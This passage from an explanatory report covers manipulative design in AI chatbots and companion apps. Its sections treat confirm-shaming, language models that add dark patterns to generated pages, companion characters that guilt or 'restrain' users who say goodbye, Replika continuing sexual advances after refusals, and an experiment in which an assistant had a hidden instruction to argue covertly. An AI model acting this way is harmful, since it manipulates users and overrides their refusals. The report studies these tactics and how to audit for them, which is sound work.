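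The annotators disagreed about 8 of the 100 cases, mostly over when a sales technique becomes manipulative. That is a low rate for such a vague boundary. The totals are less useful for ranking the apps, because an app with more screens has more places for a dark pattern, and a small "X" counts as much as having no way out. The walk-throughs were short and used new accounts, so they could miss designs that appear only after months of use. The walk-throughs also date from November 2025, and these apps change quickly.

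The audit was not designed to measure how users respond. The comparison by Guo and colleagues suggests that most people can resist the most common problem, the oversized button, on any given occasion. But annotators recorded 15 dark patterns on the companion apps' subscription pages and another 20 in adverts for subscriptions inside the apps. Because the apps kept repeating the pitch, even a small chance of giving in each time could add up.

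Users' complaints offer some support for the findings. The team searched the apps' negative reviews on the Google Play Store and read the 20 that best matched each type of problem. For choice architecture, two to nine of the 20 were relevant, depending on the app. One reviewer of Linky wrote that "you can't cancel subscriptions". This kind of search can confirm that a complaint exists, but it is weak evidence of how many users share it.

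### Confirm-shaming

Confirm-shaming leaves the decline control visible but makes it unpleasant to use. On a shopping site, the customer usually has to click an option that insults them to close the pop-up. A companion app can instead present leaving as cruelty to a character. According to 404 Media, when a user tries to leave a chat in the app Cute AI, it displays a plea to stay with two options, "no problem" and "still leave cruelly". The first sounds like a friendly reply, so a user in a hurry might tap it without noticing that they have agreed to stay. The second lets the user leave, but they have to choose an option that describes leaving as cruel.

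The people in Guo and colleagues' study mostly resisted shaming, but they were doing assigned tasks on websites they had no feelings about. Someone who has talked to the same character every night for a year might find it much harder to tap a decline option that uses the word "cruelly", though no experiment has yet shown how much harder.

A milder case is ChatGPT's break reminder, a pop-up OpenAI added that suggests taking a break during very long sessions. Joshi and colleagues note that "Keep chatting" is a large black button, while the other option, "This was helpful", is small text with no outline. That label doesn't make clear that it is the way to stop. 404 Media notes that the pop-up also has no option for someone who didn't find it helpful or who wants to leave for another reason.

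OpenAI describes these reminders as gentle. Madhyamam's *OpenAI adds “take-a-break” prompts to ChatGPT, aims to curb emotional over-reliance* quotes the company as saying it cares about "whether you leave the product having done what you came for". It is odd to suggest a break and then make continuing the most attractive choice, though users can close ChatGPT as easily as before, and a badly designed reminder may still be better than none. Two equal buttons reading "Keep chatting" and "Take a break" would fix most of the problem.

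### How AI-built interfaces acquire these designs

A developer who asks a language model for a checkout page can get a hidden decline control without wanting one. The model learned to write web pages from existing pages, many of which contain dark patterns. If the developer then asks for a page that sells more, the model tends to produce designs often used for that goal, such as countdown timers and oversized "buy" buttons. The page works and looks professional, so it can pass the developer's checks with the decline control still hidden.

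Krauß and colleagues tested this in *"Create a Fear of Missing Out"* (2025). They asked 20 people to use ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4, to make a product overview or checkout page for an imaginary online shop. Participants then asked for changes in neutral terms, such as making a sale more likely. All 20 pages ended up with at least one deceptive design, with an average of five and a maximum of nine. Only four participants expressed concern about the results.

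An honest designer can meet a request to sell more with clearer photographs or a better returns policy. Such a request does ask for persuasion, so one could argue that the participants were partly asking for this. But a small shop owner who made the same request would not have asked for a trick, and might never learn that the page contained one.

For *Hidden Darkness in LLM-Generated Designs* (2025), Chen and colleagues had versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Llama produce 312 components for shopping sites, such as search boxes and product reviews. More than a third contained at least one dark pattern, and the patterns were more common in components tied to the company's interests. Many of the patterns hid important information or limited what users could do. Guo and colleagues later used language models to write the dark patterns for their own experiment. Because they asked for these patterns,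 their study doesn't show how often models add them unprompted. But most participants didn't notice any changes to the websites, which suggests that generated dark patterns are hard to notice.

GPT-4 is now an old model, and current models may produce fewer of these designs or make them harder to notice. The bigger change may be that nobody checks the page. A shop owner sees a generated checkout page before customers do, but if a model builds a new screen for each user during a conversation, the company may never see a version that leaves out "No thanks".

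### Hard cases

A highlighted option is not always manipulative. If a customer asks which plan suits her and the app highlights the cheapest one that covers her needs, the highlight gives her information. If the app highlights the most expensive plan whatever she needs, the "recommended" label reflects only the company's profit. The annotators in the companion-app audit had most trouble with cases like these, where ordinary promotion is hard to distinguish from manipulation. Even an honest recommendation should leave the other options readable and just as easy to choose.

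One confirmation before a permanent deletion is also fine. People tap the wrong thing, and Dana might lose three years of financial records. The confirmation should describe what will disappear and offer "Delete" and "Keep" with equal prominence. A second confirmation is harder to defend because it catches very few mistakes that the first one would miss. Cancelling a subscription usually needs even less protection, since the customer can subscribe again.

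Sometimes friction protects the user from other people. WhatsApp has a good reason to require some proof of identity before it deletes an account, since otherwise anyone could delete a stranger's. But this doesn't justify making a person who has lost their phone wait up to a year if they can prove who they are in another way, and it doesn't justify leaving out any mention of the regulator in the chatbot's answers.

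Banks sometimes make accepting harder than refusing, for example by delaying a large payment to an unfamiliar account in case the customer is being tricked. The bank gains little from the delay, and the customer may avoid losing their savings. Dana's wait before withdrawing from her savings was similar, except that she had requested it. Friction deserves more suspicion when the company that adds it also profits from the people who give up. Profit alone doesn't prove manipulation, because the delay may also protect people, but the company should then be able to name the mistake or fraud it prevents.

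### A symmetry test

Most hidden decline controls show up when someone compares saying yes with saying no. In Dana's app, the comparison looks like this:

| | What to compare | Saying yes | Saying no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | Taps, messages, screens and waiting time until the choice takes effect | One tap | A command to discover and type, then two more offers |
| Visibility | Size, contrast and position, or whether the suggested replies include the option | A labelled button | Nothing on the screen |
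| Wording | Whether the company describes both choices in the same tone | "Keep my plan" | A remark about giving up on her savings in March |

One way to judge an insulting label on a decline button is to imagine a similar insult on the accept button. No company would label its renewal button "Yes, I enjoy wasting money", so it should not put an equivalent insult on its cancel button.

Counting the steps takes some judgement, because a tester should leave out any that protect the user, such as the single confirmation before deletion. Software can do part of this work. Pandey describes a tool that flags a website when finishing a task takes more than three extra clicks, or when the control for closing a box is off the screen or less than 30 percent opaque. Its mistakes included flagging legitimate cookie notices and assertive but harmless pop-ups. Fixed thresholds can also miss real cases,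 since a tiny but fully opaque "X" would pass the opacity check.

Testing a chatbot takes repeated conversations. The tester could write 20 ordinary requests to upgrade and 20 to cancel, including indirect ones such as "I can't afford this any more", and send each several times from test accounts. They could then measure the share of requests that the chatbot carries out and how many messages each one takes. The tester should check the billing record as well as the reply, in case the chatbot only claims to have cancelled.

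A design can pass the comparison and still be unfair. Two equal buttons don't help much if the company has already switched on data sharing and treats silence as consent, so the tester should also check what happens when the user does nothing. Counting steps won't reveal an omitted right, but the tester can look for one by asking the chatbot what options a user has and comparing the answer with the company's published terms. The gap between WhatsApp's hidden notes and its privacy policy was found in roughly this way.

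## Repeated pressure after refusal

A system puts repeated pressure on someone when it responds to a clear refusal by asking again instead of acting on the answer. By now Dana has found the cancel command and typed it, but the chatbot still doesn't cancel. It offers a free month, and when she turns that down, it brings up her savings.

### What counts as a refusal

A refusal is anything a person does that an ordinary listener would take to mean "I don't want this" or "I want to stop". Examples include typing "no", tapping a decline button, downvoting an unwelcome message, and choosing "friend" over "romantic partner" as the role of an app's character. A refusal counts even if the person gives no reason. Silence usually isn't a refusal, because the person may have put the phone down. "Not now" is a refusal only for the moment.

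A refusal covers the purpose of a request as well as its wording, so Dana's refusal also covers the free month. It holds until she raises the subject again or something relevant to her decision changes.

Someone who says goodbye to a chatbot is refusing only to continue the current conversation, not to have another one tomorrow. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) searched three collections of chatbot conversations for 60 common farewells. Farewells appeared in 23 percent of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12 percent in each of the other two collections. In the longest conversations, the figure passed 50 percent. In Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), De Freitas calls the goodbye "a voluntary signal that you’re about to leave", which a company that earns money from engagement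 may be tempted to exploit.

A goodbye between people is rarely final, and a friend who answers "Already?" does nothing wrong. De Freitas himself says that people may say goodbye ten times before they go. But a friend eventually needs to sleep, while a chatbot can continue all night, so the conversation ends only when the user ends it.

### What counts as renewing the request

The simplest way to keep pressing after a refusal is to repeat the same question. A second way adds an emotional appeal, such as the remark about Dana's savings. A third asks the person to accept something smaller, such as a free month, a pause or one last question. Refusing something small can feel ungracious, and accepting it keeps the person from leaving, as the company wanted.

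Repeated pressure after refusal can come through notifications after a conversation ends. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions, 13 of whom also shared parts of their chats. When one woman visited her human boyfriend, her AI companion sent notifications asking where she was and why she was with "a person and not me right now". Messages that make her account for her absence are closer to this pattern than an ordinary reminder the day after a goodbye, which would not repeat any pressure because she never refused to come back.

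A company can still tell a departing customer something useful. The simplest test is whether the refusal has already taken effect. Dana can ignore "Your plan has ended, and you can come back at half price until June" and her plan stays cancelled, but if the same offer comes before the cancellation, ignoring it leaves her subscribed.

Chatbots can easily keep pressing a user who has refused, even if nobody planned it, because a typed "no" only adds a line to the next prompt. Unless the product stores the refusal and applies it to later chats and notifications, the refusal may disappear as soon as a new conversation begins.

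### How repetition adds up

If each request has a 5 percent chance of success, regardless of earlier refusals, the chance of refusing ten in a row is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent, so about 40 percent of people give in by the tenth request. The same formula applies to customers who give up partway through a series of cancellation screens. The share who give in passes one half at the fourteenth request, and a language model can write fourteen requests at almost no cost.

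As with those screens, though, people differ, so real requests are not independent. The last column of this table assumes that one person in ten has a 50 percent chance of giving in to each request and that the rest never give in.

| Requests | Everyone has a 5% chance each time | One in ten has a 50% chance, the rest none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 10% | 7.5% |
| 5 | 23% | 9.7% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% |

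The first request has the same success rate in both cases, so a company that has asked only once can't tell which kind of customers it has. If they are like those in the last column, nearly all later requests go to people who will never agree.

Each request also changes the chance that the next one succeeds. People get tired, and the reasons they give help the chatbot choose its next offer, but they also get annoyed, and some leave. Luguri and Strahilevitz found acceptance rates of 26 percent under mild obstruction and 42 percent under aggressive obstruction, excluding people who quit the experiment. The California Privacy Protection Agency (2022) published slides in which Strahilevitz also calculates the rates with dropouts counted as refusals. The mild rate falls only to 25 percent, but the aggressive rate falls to 37 percent, which means that roughly one person in eight in that group quit.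 The designs combined repetition with other tricks, so the experiment can't show how much effect repetition had by itself.

When a customer who is trying to cancel gives up partway through, the company benefits because the subscription continues. Suppose that 5 percent of customers accept each offer, and that a fifth of those who refuse then close the chat in irritation. Of 1,000 customers who face up to three offers, 117 accept one, 444 leave angry and 439 reach the end and cancel. The company still has 561 paying customers, most of whom never accepted an offer.

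### The audit of 1,200 goodbyes

De Freitas and his co-authors ran the most detailed study of what companion apps do when a user tries to leave. They tested five popular apps and one they expected to behave better, Flourish, a wellness app owned by a public benefit corporation. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four messages with a character and then sending a stock goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers recorded the character's reply and repeated the test 200 times on each app.

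Two people sorted the replies by hand and almost always agreed. They judged 59 percent of PolyBuzz's replies manipulative, 57 percent of Talkie's, 31 percent of Replika's, 26.5 percent of Character.AI's, 13.5 percent of Chai's and none of Flourish's. The study's headline figure of 37.4 percent is the average for the first five apps. Including Flourish would lower it to about 31 percent. The study describes the 1,200 farewells as real, but only the apps' replies to them were real.

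The paper's definition of manipulation was fairly broad. The most common tactic, called premature exit, includes "You're leaving already?", which many people would find friendly. Even if one discards every reply that used this tactic, about a quarter of the five apps' replies still contained another, such as guilt or a character who grabs the user's arm.

### The experiments

The audit did not test whether the tactics work, so in Study 2 the researchers built a chatbot, Jessie, on GPT-4 and analysed the behaviour of 1,161 people who talked to it for 15 minutes. Each person then had to send one of three ready-made goodbyes. Jessie gave either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative replies from the audit, and people could leave or continue for up to ten more minutes. The table gives average results after Jessie's reply. The audit column shows how often each tactic appeared among the manipulative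 replies in the audit. The percentages add up to more than 100 because some replies used more than one tactic.

| Reply to the goodbye | Example | Share in the audit | Further messages | Extra seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | "Goodbye and take care" | | 0.23 | 16 |
| Fear of missing out | "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 15.5% | 3.60 | 98 |
| Restraint | "No, you're not going" | 13.4% | 1.59 | 63 |
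| Pressure to respond | "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 19.8% | 1.46 | 55 |
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 34.2% | 0.98 | 43 |
| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21.1% | 0.93 | 42 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | | 3.2% | Not tested | Not tested |

Every manipulative reply kept people longer than the neutral one, and the researchers report an increase of up to 14 times. That multiple is large mainly because people in the neutral group hardly wrote anything more. The "one more thing" reply drew about three and a half extra messages, averaging fewer than five words each, and kept people for an extra 82 seconds.

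A further message can also be a second goodbye. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that had continued, 50 for each manipulative reply, and found that 75.4 percent of these people said again that they were leaving. The figure excludes people who left at once, since they sent no further messages. Still, a company that counted all these messages as engagement would be counting many attempts to leave.

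Study 3 tested whether a longer acquaintance matters by having 1,160 people talk to the chatbot for either 5 or 15 minutes before the goodbye. "One more thing" worked again, about equally well after either length. So the tactic doesn't need a relationship to work, but 15 minutes is too short to show whether a relationship would change its effect.

In Study 4, 1,137 people read a short exchange from an invented app and rated how they would react, on scales of 0 to 100. The average intention to stop using the app was 46 after a neutral reply, 74 after the restraint and 70 after "I need you". After "one more thing", the most effective tactic in Study 2, it was 43, so that tactic did the company no visible harm. People still rated all five replies as more manipulative than the neutral one, so they seem to have noticed something about "one more thing" and not minded much. De Freitas's remark in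 Karpas (2026), *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people are bad at detecting this tactic is therefore a little too strong.

The 2025 version is a working paper. HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026) includes a newer summary for a talk De Freitas was to give in August 2026. The summary reports the same main results and adds that curiosity keeps fewer people in the conversation when they perceive an intent to manipulate. If that holds up, pointing out the manipulation may weaken it.

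The main weakness of the experiments is that none of the participants had decided to leave. The researchers told them when to say goodbye and what words to use, at the end of a paid task with a stranger. Someone tired at midnight might leave more firmly, while a long-time user of a companion app might leave less firmly. The audit is also limited because it recorded only one reply to one goodbye, so it measured how often apps renew the request once, not how long they continue.

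### Why people give in

The researchers also asked people how they had felt just after the reply, then used mediation analysis to estimate which feelings accounted for the extra messages. This is weaker evidence than the comparison between replies, because the researchers didn't control how people felt.

"One more thing" worked because people were curious, and leaving meant not finding out what the thing was. Everyone in that group whose continued conversation the researchers read showed curiosity, often by asking about it.

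More surprisingly, anger accounted for some of the extra messages and words after each of the five manipulative replies, but not for extra time. People apparently wrote something short and sharp, such as "Are you threatening me?", and left. An angry reply still gives the chatbot another turn, and a system trained on message counts can't easily distinguish it from interest.

Many others kept talking out of politeness. About 43 percent of the people in the continued conversations answered courteously, some even after the chatbot had "grabbed" them. One person answered Jessie's repeated pleas with "You have been more than enough". Most people learn early that it is rude to walk away from someone who is speaking, and they seem to apply the rule to software too.

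Guilt had no measurable effect in the experiment, and the researchers had doubted that 15 minutes would produce much. Longer relationships may be different. One of the women Chen and Hiniker interviewed had decided to delete her companion app after an exam, but the farewell conversation made her think that maybe she shouldn't. Another spent her mornings assuring a companion that she really loved it, because it kept asking. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) examined 3,930 Reddit posts that a classifier had judged relevant to teenagers, and found that knowing the companion was artificial did not prevent guilt or a sense of obligation. Both studies rely on people who chose to talk or post about their experiences, so they show that such guilt occurs but not how common it is.

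Fatigue is one obvious way repeated pressure could work. *Dark Patterns in Online Shopping* (Voigt et al., 2021) notes that repeated pop-ups can annoy shoppers so much that they buy something just to get past them. The goodbye experiments could hardly test this because people were free to leave after one reply. Fatigue probably matters more in cancellation chats, where people who leave early keep paying.

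### Whether a longer stay is a harm

If someone says goodnight, gets drawn back into the conversation and enjoys another half hour, it isn't obvious that anyone has harmed them. People often stay out later than they planned and are glad they did.

The data give this defence little support. In Study 3, people rated how enjoyable it would be to continue, on a scale of 0 to 100. After the 15-minute chat, the average was 57 with the "one more thing" reply and 58 with the neutral one. After the 5-minute chat, it was 58 and 56. These differences could easily be due to chance. Curiosity, however, rose by 15 to 18 points. People who got the "one more thing" reply stayed longer, but they didn't expect to enjoy continuing any more than people who got the neutral one.

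However, the questions were about *expected* enjoyment. Nobody asked people afterwards whether they had liked the extra minutes, so some may have enjoyed them more than they expected. The averages were also slightly above the midpoint of the scale, which suggests that the typical participant wasn't miserable. Still, the data show that longer chats are not evidence of happier users, and companies shouldn't cite them as such.

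Losing 82 seconds on one evening is trivial. Over a year of evenings it would add up to about eight hours, though the trick would probably wear off before then. The stronger objection is that a reply that works by getting around someone's decision to leave is manipulative, even if they enjoy the next minute. Most people whose conversations continued said again that they were leaving.

### Replika users who said no

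The harm is clearer when the refused request is sexual. For *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025) collected 154,315 Google Play reviews of Replika from September 2017 to October 2023. They kept the negative reviews within a certain length, about 35,000, and used GPT-3.5 to search them for complaints of unwanted sexual behaviour. People then checked the 1,040 reviews it flagged and kept 800.

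In 177 of the 800 reviews (22 percent), users described behaviour that persisted despite their discomfort or objections. Some had typed "no" or "stop" several times. Another code, which could overlap with the first, covered 85 reviews that described failed safety measures. These users had tried to refuse by downvoting messages, using commands meant to stop a conversation, or choosing a non-romantic relationship in the settings. One had chosen "brother" to avoid advances but still received them.

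In 93 reviews, users complained that the chatbot started something romantic or sexual and the app then asked them to pay for a subscription to continue. It is impossible to tell from reviews whether anyone at the company designed that sequence.

Reviews also cannot establish how often this happened. The 800 reviews are about 2 percent of the negative ones, many were too short to classify, and nobody could check a complaint against the chat itself. *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (2024) offers some support from a different source, conversations that Replika users had shared on Reddit. It includes users whose chatbots kept making advances after an explicit rejection, one of whom wrote that the chatbots "need to be taught about consent". Some of the same people may have written both reviews and Reddit posts.

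Complaints peaked at just under 3 percent of a month's reviews around December 2022, when Replika extended erotic selfies to male avatars. They fell sharply after the company restricted sexual features in early 2023. The company could evidently reduce the behaviour, so it was not an unavoidable result of using language models.

The problem has not ended with that version of Replika. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants, who used a different app, complained that her companion turned every subject into something sexual. Another started a romance on Character.AI with a user-made character based on a figure from a book she hadn't read. It insulted her and told her what not to wear, and when she tried to break up with it, it threatened suicide. She knew it wasn't a person, but the experience left her scared to try another AI relationship.

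### Hard cases

A single "Are you sure?" is rarely a problem. In Study 2, everyone who clicked the button to end the conversation got that question, with two plain answers to choose from. The neutral group got it too, and its members still left after 16 seconds on average. But users lose nothing by ending a chat, unlike deleting an account, so a goodbye doesn't need confirmation.

A doctor may be right to persist when a patient turns down an operation. If the doctor returns the next day with a new scan and asks what worried the patient, the doctor is offering new information, the refusal stands in the meantime, and the patient has more at stake than the doctor does. Persistence can be justified for a chatbot too. If a user describes crushing chest pain and refuses to call an ambulance, the chatbot should urge them again, probably more than once, because a person who refuses in a panic may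 not have thought it through. The company gains nothing from this, and the user can still close the app. None of these reasons would justify a chatbot using the same approach to sell a subscription.

Some people say no as part of a game. A user who has asked for a pirate adventure may shout "Never!" at the captain and would be disappointed if the captain apologised and stopped. This complicates the audit, because the researchers chose popular characters at random on three of the apps, and a line about grabbing someone's arm may have suited a few of them. But "I'm going to log off now" refers to the app, not the story, so the reply should treat it as sincere.

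When it isn't clear whether a refusal is part of the story, the chatbot can step out of the story and ask once. An unnecessary question interrupts the game for a few seconds, which is less harmful than continuing after a real refusal, as happened to the Replika users.

### Visible signs

The clearest sign of repeated pressure is a reply to "no" that makes a new request without confirming the refusal. An example is "Before I do that, can I ask why?" when the cancellation won't go through until the user answers. A reply such as "Done, your plan has ended" confirms the cancellation and applies no pressure. Offers that shrink with each refusal are another sign.

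A user can refuse without explaining, because any reason gives the chatbot something to answer. Closing the window isn't rude, since there is no one to offend. If the chatbot says it has "one more thing" to add, that can wait until tomorrow, and if it has nothing to add then, it probably had nothing to add in the first place. Someone cancelling a subscription, however, should stay until the cancellation is confirmed, even if the conversation gets irritating.

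An auditor should refuse more than once. *CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) used simulated users to push ten models, each playing a companion, toward harmful behaviour, including manipulation and control. On average, the models failed in 9.8 percent of one-turn conversations and 28.1 percent of seven-turn ones. Only about 16 percent of the seven-turn failures began with the first reply, so a test that stopped there would have missed most of them. The simulated users were trying to cause trouble, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary chats. To test goodbyes, the auditor could send five in a row, count how many replies ask the user to stay, and then leave the account alone for a day to see what notifications arrive.

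## Why personalization at scale raises the risk

None of the four patterns needs personalization. Shops show the same false timer to everybody, and "one more thing" held people in conversation with a chatbot they had met 15 minutes earlier. A common argument says that the patterns become more dangerous when an AI system adapts them to each person and runs them on millions of people. It has five premises:

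1. AI systems gather or infer enough about individuals to adapt messages to them.
2. An adapted message influences people more strongly than a general one.
3. Each attempt costs almost nothing, and its result can improve the next.
4. Each person sees a different message in private, so nobody sees the pattern.
5. Defences do not grow at the same rate.

One premise can be false while the others hold. If personalized messages were no more persuasive than general ones, a company could still cheaply make millions of attempts in private and keep whatever worked, but that would be a reason to worry about scale rather than personalization.

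### What systems know about each person

*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) divides personalized persuasion into two steps, working out what a person is like and then writing a message to suit them. Software had automated much of the first step before chatbots became common, by estimating personality from Facebook likes, card spending and phone sensors. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024) reports that language models can infer political preferences from as little as a single tweet, though their guesses about emotional states are rougher, as the section on urgency described.

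Chatbots also collect information while helping people. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot remembered earlier conversations, another group's had a summary of a long personal questionnaire, and the third group's had no information about them. People in all three groups disclosed more as the days passed, and disclosures seemed to grow fastest with the chatbot that remembered earlier conversations. Yet people in that group did not report opening up more than the others did.

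How much information a system needs about a person depends on what it is being used to do. In the experiments described below, some models received a single personality trait and others received six facts from a form, so the first premise is easy to meet for messages of that kind. A personality profile also lasts. When Matz and colleagues retested people after six to nine months, the new scores correlated with the old ones at about 0.88.

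A wrong profile can be worse than none, though. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) tested donation appeals and found that messages written for the wrong kind of person consistently did worse than generic ones. A company that guesses badly therefore hurts its own results, at least when the guess shows in the message.

### Whether tailoring makes a message stronger

The evidence here conflicts, partly because researchers mean different things by "personalized".

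Matz and colleagues used ChatGPT and an earlier OpenAI model to write ads and political speeches for people with a particular trait, such as extraversion or a strong sense of loyalty. Of the 33 effects they tested, 30 went in the expected direction and 20 were statistically significant. But in many of these tests, they checked whether, say, extraverts preferred an iPhone ad written for extraverts to one written for introverts. Extraverts might prefer the first ad because it suited them or because the second put them off, so this comparison doesn't show whether a tailored ad beats an ordinary one, which is what an advertiser would want to know.

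In the last of their studies, ChatGPT wrote a separate ad for each of 297 people, based on the trait on which they differed most from the average. People who first saw a personal ad for a weekend in Rome said they would pay $117 more than people who first saw a generic one, on a scale that went up to $2,000. When the researchers compared each person's answers to both ads, the gap was $58. For a pair of sneakers, the personal ad made no clear difference. Nobody paid for anything, so these figures show what people said they would do.

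Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, set up ten-minute online debates between 900 participants and either GPT-4 or another person. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. The odds that participants would agree more with their opponent afterwards were 81.2 percent higher when the opponent was GPT-4 with this information than when it was a human without it.

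That figure combines the effect of the facts with the effect of replacing a human with GPT-4, but people often quote it as the effect of personalization. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), for instance, cites it as part of a consensus on the "decisive role" of personalization. Without the facts, GPT-4's odds were 21.9 percent above the human baseline. Dividing the two odds ratios, 1.812 by 1.219, gives about 1.49, so the facts raised the odds by roughly 49 percent. That is still a lot, but the evidence for it is fairly thin (*P* = 0.04, from 150 debates of each kind). It is also unclear how GPT-4 used the facts, since its replies had much the same tone and style with and without them.

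The largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), found a much smaller effect from personalization. In it, 76,977 British adults talked to models that were trying to change their minds about political issues. The researchers personalized the conversations by putting the person's opinion and reasons into the prompt, training models on conversations that included personal data, or using such data to choose the most promising reply. On average, personalization moved opinions by an extra 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, and none of these methods added more than one point. Telling the model to use plenty of facts and evidence added 2.29 points over a plain instruction to persuade.

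| | Matz and colleagues | Salvi and colleagues | Hackenburg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,788 | 900 | 76,977 |
| Setting | Ads and speeches to read | Ten-minute debates | Conversations of about nine minutes |
| Meaning of "personalized" | Usually one trait or moral value | Six facts about the person | The person's opinion and reasons, sometimes with nine more facts |
| Fairest comparison | Personal ad against generic ad | GPT-4 with the facts against GPT-4 without | Models with the information against models without |
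| Result | $117 more for a trip, no clear effect for sneakers | Odds of greater agreement about 49% higher | 0.43 points more |

#### Why the results differ

Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) found in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* that people rated political ads as more persuasive when the ads matched their personality, but a rating doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. For this reason, *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) treats liking a message and being moved by it as separate outcomes. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* reviewed early studies, including three that measured people's attitudes directly. None of the three found a significant advantage for targeted messages.

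A profile may also add less in a conversation, because people tell a chatbot what they think and it can answer their actual objections without a file on them. Dana's app, for example, could learn why she wants to leave by asking her. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, and the advantage for GPT-4.5 was 52 percent. Some of that advantage probably came from the chatbots adapting to what people said, although the conversations also gave people more to read. If so, the "unpersonalized" chatbots in these experiments were already personalizing a good deal.

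Researchers also disagree about which personal information is worth using to tailor messages. An earlier study by Hackenburg and Margetts found that tailoring messages to people's demographics added nothing. Teeny and Matz argued that this did not settle the question, because tailoring a message to a trait someone doesn't care about should not make it more convincing. They expected personality and moral values to work better. In their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts agreed that their result could be a "lower bound" on what AI can do. The large 2025 study used much richer data and still found little benefit, but it did not test personality.

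#### Newer experiments

Studies from 2026 have mostly weakened the case for a large effect of personalization. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, asked 407 people whether an invented city should follow its experts' advice and set aside money for the risks of a flood barrier. An assistant running on GPT-5.4 then argued against the experts, explaining its points to some people through their job or hobby. The plain, neutral assistant persuaded people most. Tailoring and a warm tone each made the assistant less persuasive when used alone, but not when combined. In every group, most people who had accepted the experts' advice rejected it after the chat, so the assistant hardly needed tailoring to influence them.

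That tailoring was clumsy, since the assistant announced that it would explain things "based on your background". A subtler version might do better. The relationship-advice study by Akbulut and colleagues found something similar. After the first session, people with the personalized chatbots were less inclined to follow the advice, perhaps because it seemed presumptuous, but the gap had narrowed considerably by the fifth day. The chatbot was not trying to persuade anyone, so the study is only indirect evidence about persuasion.

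Yazan and colleagues also describe how personalization can look effective when it isn't. In three political experiments by Lin and colleagues, an after-the-fact analysis ranked personalization as the chatbots' most effective strategy. Lin and colleagues then ran a fourth experiment with a comparison group whose chatbot did not personalize, and found no significant difference.

On average, tailoring probably makes a good general message slightly more effective, perhaps more so in advertising than in politics, and it can backfire when people notice it. But these experiments all tailored the content of a message, and none tested a false deadline aimed at someone worried about debt, the gap noted in the section on urgency.

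### Eight weeks of covert argument

Current models persuade people well once a conversation starts. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments with 19,145 people, in which leading models persuaded people more effectively than standard campaign advertisements. But people in such experiments have agreed to discuss the topic, while in ordinary use a chatbot with a hidden aim has to find a way to bring it up.

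Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested covert persuasion in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, using an assistant they built. The 3,160 participants first spent four weeks getting to know it, and many also supplied a document in which their usual chatbot described their preferences. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant had a hidden instruction to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. Everyone else had an ordinary assistant. At the end, some of them had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

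The eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point, which could be chance, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. A more sensitive three-question measure showed a small covert effect, about a tenth the size of the open conversation's effect.

The covert assistant seldom had a chance to argue, bringing up basic income in only about 3.4 percent of conversations. Forty percent of its users never saw the subject mentioned, even though the researchers had added an economics story and suggested topics to the app. When the assistant did raise it, it typically wrote about 54 words on the subject, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Repetition didn't seem to help. People whose habits gave the assistant more openings had over twice as many conversations in which it tried to persuade them as those whose habits gave it few, but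 they were no more persuaded.

The comparison is a little unfair to the covert method because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately. Among people who had given the assistant an opening in the last 24 hours, the covert effect was nearly three times as large as it was overall, but still less than a third of the open effect.

This is good evidence against the fear that a familiar assistant can change its users' political views without their noticing. It is less reassuring in Dana's case, because she raises the subject of her subscription herself by asking to cancel, whereas the political assistant had to wait for someone to mention money or work. The company also needs only one decision from her that evening, not a lasting change of mind.

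### What a small average can hide

If tailoring an offer raises the share of people who accept it from 2.0 percent to 2.2 percent, 2,000 more people in every million accept. An experiment would need about 80,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting this difference, which is more than Hackenburg and colleagues had in all their groups combined. A company with a million customers could run that experiment on its own app.

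An average also doesn't show who those people are. A rise of 0.2 percentage points could mean that everyone became slightly more likely to accept, or that 2 percent of users became 10 points more likely to accept and the rest did not change. Among a million users, both cases produce 2,000 extra acceptances, but in the second they all come from 20,000 people whose chance of accepting rose from 2 percent to 12 percent. If those are the users in debt, an effect that looks negligible on average does them serious harm.

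The average of 0.43 points that Hackenburg and colleagues found and the one point in the covert experiment are both compatible with a pattern like this. Velez and colleagues checked some groups separately. The effect looked larger among people who had trusted the assistant beforehand, but the difference could easily be due to chance. None of these experiments was designed to compare people in debt or distress with everyone else. The example isn't evidence that such a concentration is likely, and the same arithmetic applies to good effects, such as a reminder that gets 2,000 more people vaccinated.

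### Cheap attempts that learn from their results

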